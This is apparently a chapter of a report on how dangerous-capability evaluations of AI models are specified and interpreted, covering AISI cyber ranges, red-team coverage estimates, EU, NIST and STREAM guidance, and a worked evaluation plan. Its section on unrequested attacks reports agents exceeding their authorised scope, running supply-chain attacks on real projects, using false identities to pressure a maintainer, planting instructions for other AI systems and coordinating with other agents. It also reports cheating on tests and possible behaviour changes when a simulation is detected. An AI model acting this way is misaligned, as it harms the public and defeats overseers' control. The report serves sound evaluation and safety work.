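Evaluators can avoid listing every method by specifying only the outcome. The task "exploit this flaw" specifies a method, while "take control of this network" lets the model use any method it can find. By Wang's law for disjunctions, a claim that a model can't achieve the outcome covers every method, but separate claims that it can't use each method don't establish that it can't achieve the outcome.

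AISI's newest simulated network, Zero Energy, is a test of this kind. AISI's earlier network, "The Last Ones", was weakly defended and contained a planted route to the goal. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted route, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The agents received one objective, to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

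In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved the range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range.

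Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agents formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. If it had given the models a list of known techniques to try, it would have tested their ability to use those techniques instead, and might well have found less.

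A model may also take a route that no person would consider. In the library example, it could read 40 years of committee records in a few minutes and find a forgotten rule that lets any branch cancel fines after a flood. A red team that asked how a clever teenager would escape her fines would probably not list this route, because no teenager would read the records.

Describing the outcome doesn't guarantee complete coverage, because a model can use only the routes that the test environment contains. Zero Energy had no real users to deceive, no cloud services and no internet connection. It had automatic protection but no security staff. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Each of these choices removed some routes or made others easier.

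A mistake in the set-up also changed the task. AISI had meant the models to break into the network's outward-facing computers first, but a misconfigured router let them reach the protected internal systems directly. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but much weaker evidence of whether they could get in. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

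A failure on an outcome task is also hard to interpret. The reports of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't show whether it came close or which ability it lacked. Tasks that specify a method are better for finding this out.

### Estimating what a red team has missed

How often a red team finds the same routes gives some indication of how many it has missed. If the team keeps finding the same few, it has probably found most of those that its methods can reach. If nearly every finding is different, there are probably many more to find.

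The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, turns this idea into a number. If a team has made *N* findings, and *n*₁ routes appear exactly once among them, the estimated probability that the next finding will be a new route is

*n*₁ / *N*.

Suppose a red team has recorded 200 successful attacks on a model, and 30 of the attack routes appear only once. The estimated chance that the next successful attack uses a new route is 30/200, or 15 per cent, so about three of the next 20 should use new routes.

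This works because the next finding should be much like a randomly chosen earlier one. If any one of the 200 findings had come last, it would have been new to the team only if none of the other 199 used the same route. That is true of the 30 findings whose routes appear only once, so the chance that the next finding uses a new route should be about 15 per cent.

This estimate assumes that every finding is an independent random draw from the same set of routes, with fixed probabilities. Even if that is true, the estimate is uncertain. If another 20 routes appeared exactly twice, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, using a standard approximation.

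The 85 per cent is a share of future findings, not of routes. The missing 15 per cent could consist of 15 routes that each account for 1 per cent of findings, or of 1,500 routes that each account for 0.01 per cent. The estimate also gives no extra weight to the routes that would do the most harm.

Red teams seldom meet the sampling assumption. Testers who copy each other's successes produce many repeats and few routes that appear only once, so the estimate is too low. The estimate may be too high if testers earn a bonus for each new route, because they avoid repeats. If the team records each route only the first time, *n*₁ equals *N* and the estimate is 100 per cent, however thorough the search was.

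The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides its routes. Sorting 12,000 incidents into seven broad types would almost certainly leave no type with only one incident, so the estimate would be zero, but only because the categories were broad. A team that counted every small change of wording as a separate route would get an estimate near 100 per cent from the same kind of evidence.

The estimate covers only what the same people would find using the same methods and model. Attackers may search differently, and a new model may be able to use routes that the old one could not. A low estimate is therefore more a reason for the team to change its methods than a reason to stop. A high estimate is more useful because it is direct evidence that the list is incomplete.

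### Attacks that no task requested

In July 2026, AISI discovered routes that it hadn't meant to test. It had set AI agents a hacking challenge on two simulated networks and run it 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of these runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent).

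In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

People have used false identities and poisoned software for years, so a thorough list of human methods would have included them. But a red team that studied only human attackers might not have thought of two other actions the agents took. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. An agent also planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them.

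The way AISI specified the task contributed to these actions. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe there was no solution within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits. AISI acknowledges that it didn't specifically tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary before.

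AISI had already found models cheating in its hacking tests, as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported two days before the first of these actions. AISI therefore knew that models left the intended routes, but not that their actions would involve real people.

AISI then turned the incident into a test. In the scenarios described in its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the whole environment, so the agent could not affect a real system. The agent's instructions were only to complete a hacking evaluation. GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

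Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked other targets after AISI changed the prompt to restrict it to a list of local ones. The agent often asked for permission first. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A clear "no" might have produced a lower rate, so the 29.2 per cent partly reflects the wording of that reply.

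OpenAI, by contrast, reports that in its own tests GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings may be correct, because a model can respect its limits more often across a broad set of tasks and still break them more often in one kind of hacking test. Anyone who saw results from only one of the two task lists would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

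A single unexpected attack in reports like these proves that a task list was incomplete, but the reports can't show how much it missed. The Good–Turing formula can't reliably estimate this from the July actions, because it assumes independent observations and AISI says that most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. Later agents also reused what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent either.

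The rates don't apply to ordinary use either. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block attacks, and it doesn't know how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. It is also unsure when the agents in July identified their targets as real. In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra may have detected signs that the environment was artificial and behaved differently as a result.

The rates show how often a model attacked without being asked, not how capable it is of attacking. A criminal who asked for such an attack might get one more often. On the other hand, the attacks in July failed, and a simulated success shows only that the attack worked in an environment that language models had invented, where maintainers might be easier to fool than real ones.

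In September, AISI tested for a route it already knew from July. AISI regards finding failures that no earlier model has shown as an urgent and unsolved problem. Open internet access had helped reveal the July attacks, but AISI could not reasonably keep exposing the public to them. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which protected the public but also prevented the models from attempting such attacks again.

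## Guidance and rules for specifying tasks

Developers still choose most of their own tasks and scoring rules. Three documents guide or limit that choice, with very different legal force.

The strongest is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Its safety and security chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models, and the people who led the drafting expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can follow the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code is optional, but companies must meet the legal duties behind it, which took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission due to begin a year later.

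In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a first draft of its guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2). NIST invited comments until the end of March and describes adoption as voluntary. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, built on the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The Network's advice is for outside evaluators and has no legal force either.

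The third document, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), is a proposal by researchers for what a developer should publish about its chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers don't have to follow it, but outsiders can use it to grade their reports.

| | Code of Practice | Network guidance, built on the NIST draft | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information given | Tools and scaffold must match expected use; no specific rule on hints | Prompts and tasks should resemble real use | Publish an example question and answer |
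| Elicitation | At least match what the relevant misusers could do | Tune prompts on separate questions from those used for the final score | Describe the methods and any active safeguards |
| Success condition | Developers set measurable risk levels | Score every model by the same rules | State which scores would show that a capability is present or absent |
| Reporting | Full report to the EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary | Keep complete records and report uncertainty | 28 criteria for a public report |

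### The European code

The Code's rule on elicitation comes close to Barnett and Thiergart's condition that evaluators cover every way an attacker could use the model. Developers who sign the Code promise to match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in their risk scenarios, for example by changing the scaffold, the computing budget or the prompts, or by training the model further. But the developers write those scenarios, so a developer that considers only novices will have to put less effort into elicitation than one that also considers states.

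Some provisions address common causes of misleadingly low scores. Evaluators must get adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that lower scores. The Code gives 20 working days as a suitable period for most evaluations.

The Code gives much less guidance on what counts as success. For most risks, developers define their own levels by what a model can do, and at least one level must be higher than the model has reached. A developer following this rule will therefore always be claiming that its model cannot do something, however capable its models become.

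Developers must also leave a safety margin in case their elicitation fell short, but the Code doesn't specify how large it should be. AISI's hacking experiments with larger token budgets suggest that a few percentage points wouldn't be enough.

Under the Code, a developer that claims its model can't do something must also say what would invalidate its reasoning. It must revise its report if, for example, new tools or more computation materially change what the model can do. Even without such changes, it must usually update the report on its most capable models every six months. The AI Office receives at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and can ask for more. The public may see only a summary, and so can check much less than the AI Office can.

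### American and international guidance

The Network's guidance covers tests that a program or another model can grade. It leaves out AI agents, red-teaming and trials with people, so it doesn't directly apply to simulated network attacks or the laboratory trial with novices. NIST's draft does cover agents.

The most useful distinction is between how a model produces an answer and how evaluators score it. Evaluators should score every model the same way, but they can vary the prompts and settings if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly with another.

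The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns against using the same questions to choose a prompt and to report the final score. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of answering each of 25 questions correctly, whichever of 20 prompts it receives. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 prompts will score about 36 per cent on average, by luck. The Network suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score.

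For an inability claim, this kind of luck is a conservative error, since it makes the model look more capable. The suggested split can create a worse problem when there are few tasks. If evaluators have 25 hacking tasks and save five for the final score, a model that fails all five could still have an average success rate of up to 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The Network does call its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more.

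It also advises evaluators to choose a statistic that fits their purpose. If a model succeeds at a task once in ten attempts, its average is 10 per cent, but an evaluator who counts any success will record the task as solved. The average is more useful for predicting everyday performance, while the single success is more useful for refuting a claim that the model can't do the task.

### STREAM

STREAM assesses only the quality of reporting. A developer that gave its model one attempt and no tools could still get full marks for reporting those conditions, and readers could then discount the result. McCaslin and colleagues say that nobody should use the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

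When developers claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the most important criterion is that they say which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a multiple-choice test on solving laboratory problems, on which novices score 60 per cent. A lower score by the model would be strong evidence that it lacks expert-level ability, but a higher score would be only weak evidence that it has this ability, because the test is easier than helping with real laboratory work.

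This reasoning depends on the other criteria. If a model could answer 90 per cent of the questions but refused 40 per cent of them at random, it would score 54 per cent, and the developer would wrongly rule the capability out. STREAM therefore also requires developers to describe the safeguards that were active, the elicitation methods, and the results under other test conditions. They should also say what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong.

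Publishing details of a biological test can be dangerous. STREAM lets developers black out the sensitive parts of an example test item, as long as readers can still see how difficult the item is. Developers can also give the missing details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports that predate STREAM against its standard, and notes that several developers already share many details with outside organisations. Such sharing helps the public only if those organisations can say what they found.

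### What readers can check in two inability claims

In June 2026, METR concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. METR gave three time-horizon estimates, so readers can see how much the result depends on how cheating is treated. But METR also relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and readers can't tell from METR's account whether those tests were sound.

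OpenAI claimed in August 2025 that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b fell short of "High" even after training for dangerous tasks. This claim is easier to test because the weights are public, so other researchers can train the model themselves. They can't do the same with o3, the closed model that OpenAI used for comparison.

Claims about closed models and biological weapons are the hardest to check. Outsiders can't retrain the model, the developer may have good reasons to hide the questions, and nobody can safely test the harmful act. Even a fairly detailed report leaves gaps. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' reports with the Code's elicitation rule. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes that Anthropic used flexible token limits in hacking tests and reported some results over five attempts in tests about chemical,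 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Five attempts can still easily miss a rare success.

### The prediction that inability arguments would fail

In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might resist their operators, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Transformer reported the prediction in *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. At the time, models were quickly mastering the tests that developers used to show their models were safe. One biology benchmark was released in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 per cent on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79 per cent scored by experts with internet access.

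The prediction has largely come true for hacking, though perhaps slightly late. Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step network attack by April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra had taken over the better-defended Zero Energy network by December. Those networks lacked some defences that real ones have, but a developer could no longer plausibly argue that the best models can't carry out a long attack.

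The evidence is different for biology. The large laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 found no significant increase in the number of novices who completed its core tasks, and OpenAI was still relying on an inability argument for gpt-oss that August. Neither fact shows that the argument holds for late-2026 models. For automating AI research, METR was still making an inability claim in June 2026, well over a year after the prediction.

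Shlegeris was therefore right about one important harm, but not about every harm within a year. Developers can also keep making inability claims by moving to a higher threshold, since a model that can help someone make a known weapon may still be unable to help design a new one. The older, simpler argument that a model must be safe because it does badly on benchmarks has held up much less well.

Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to switch to arguing that safeguards will prevent harm. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that researchers were "not at all" ready for this change. A developer can cite results such as GPT-5.5's score of zero on ExploitGym with OpenAI's filters on, but the argument would fail if an attacker found a way around the filters.

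### A worked evaluation plan

The library program can illustrate what evaluators may conclude when they give the same model different amounts of help. Suppose they want to know whether a small, fairly weak model can translate the program from Python to Go for a librarian who knows neither language. They first decide that a translation succeeds if it lists the same books and fines as the old program, in any order, for 50 loan files the model hasn't seen. They also fix the budget and give the model a Go compiler in every run. All the results below are invented.

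| What the model received | Successes | True success rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The goal and the Python program | 0 of 20 | At most 14% |
| The same, plus a guide to Go and a sample loan file with correct output | 2 of 20 | At most 28% |
| All of the above, plus the steps to follow | 13 of 20 | At least 44% |

The evaluators may say that the model can translate this program when someone supplies the reference material and the steps, and that it usually fails with less help. They should not say that it can't do the job without the steps, because it succeeded twice without them. A librarian who could recognise a correct program and had a 10 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).

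The results also do not show that the reference material helped. If it made no difference, the two successes among the 40 runs without steps would both fall in the group with the material about 24 per cent of the time (20/40 × 19/39). The steps, however, almost certainly helped. If they made no difference, a gap in their favour as large as the one between 2 and 13 successes would arise less than once in 2,000 such experiments.

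But that doesn't show why the steps helped. The person who wrote them might have included the name of the Go function that rounds halves to even, which would give away part of the answer. Or the model might know how to do every part but lose track of which parts it has finished. The evaluators should check the steps for such hints and read the 38 failures from the first two groups, looking for refusals, software bugs and runs that ended too early. The results also concern only one program, so they are weak evidence of how often the model could translate others.

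In the best variant to run next, the model gets the reference material, writes its own plan and then follows it. The librarian couldn't write the steps herself, but she could easily ask the model to. Evaluators should keep the budget the same, since otherwise they couldn't tell whether the plan or the extra computation had helped.

Evaluators should also decide in advance what result would matter. For example, they might count six or more successes in 20 attempts as showing that planning had helped. A model whose success rate was still 10 per cent would reach six only about 1 per cent of the time, while one whose rate had risen to 40 per cent would reach it 87 per cent of the time.

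If the model succeeds only two or three times with its own plan, the evaluators could try giving it a general outline from a programming textbook, which the librarian might also find. They could also give the detailed steps to a much weaker model to see how much the steps contribute to success.

If this had been a dangerous task, a developer who published only the 0 out of 20 would have badly misled readers, even though the number was accurate. To meet STREAM's requirement to report other test conditions, the developer would also have to publish the 2 and the 13.

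### One specification or many

Testing many specifications raises the computing cost, though that may not be the main problem. Suppose evaluators test 40 hacking tasks with three levels of information, two scaffolds and two budgets, which gives 12 specifications. With ten attempts at each task under each specification, they need 4,800 attempts. At $10 per attempt, the average in AISI's experiments, this would cost $48,000, compared with $4,000 for one specification.

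Reading the results is harder. If a person spent 15 minutes on each attempt, reading all 4,800 would take 1,200 hours. That would occupy seven or eight people full-time for the 20 days suggested in the Code. Language models can do some of the reading, as they did when CAISI searched for cheating, but people still have to check what the models find.

Evaluators can save much of this work by starting with the most generous specification that their threat model allows. If the model succeeds at least once on ten of the 40 tasks, they then run the other 11 specifications on only those ten, to find out how much help the model needs. This takes 1,500 attempts instead of 4,800. The method assumes that a model that fails with the most help would also fail with less. That is usually reasonable, but in the Cybench experiments, three of the eight models found slightly fewer flags with guidance than without.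 Evaluators should therefore also try some of the other 30 tasks under different specifications.

If everyone uses the same fixed tasks, budget and scoring, readers can compare models and follow progress over time. A fixed specification also prevents a developer from picking whichever set-up makes its model look harmless. Even a change that improves a test can prevent fair comparison with earlier results. McCaslin and colleagues describe how OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice format of a test about laboratory protocols with open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. Readers can't fairly compare the new scores with the original ones unless someone runs the same model on both versions.

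Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that his company kept its chemistry questions private because models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests. But keeping questions private also makes it harder for outsiders to check them for mistakes.

NIST has since moved some way towards tailored tests with a further draft in August, which, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), describes how organisations can build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Tailoring makes sense when organisations face different risks, although it will make their scores harder to compare.

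Evaluators should run one fixed specification on every model for comparison, then spend most of their effort searching for specifications under which a particular model succeeds. They should publish the two results separately, because the first shows how models rank and only the second can support a claim that a model cannot do the task.

The Code lets a developer skip some requirements, including independent outside evaluation, if its new model scores no higher than an accepted older one on suitable lightweight benchmarks and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. This sensibly avoids repeating work on a weaker model. But AISI found that newer models tend to gain more from larger budgets, so two models that score the same on a short, low-budget test may differ widely in capability when an attacker lets them run for longer.
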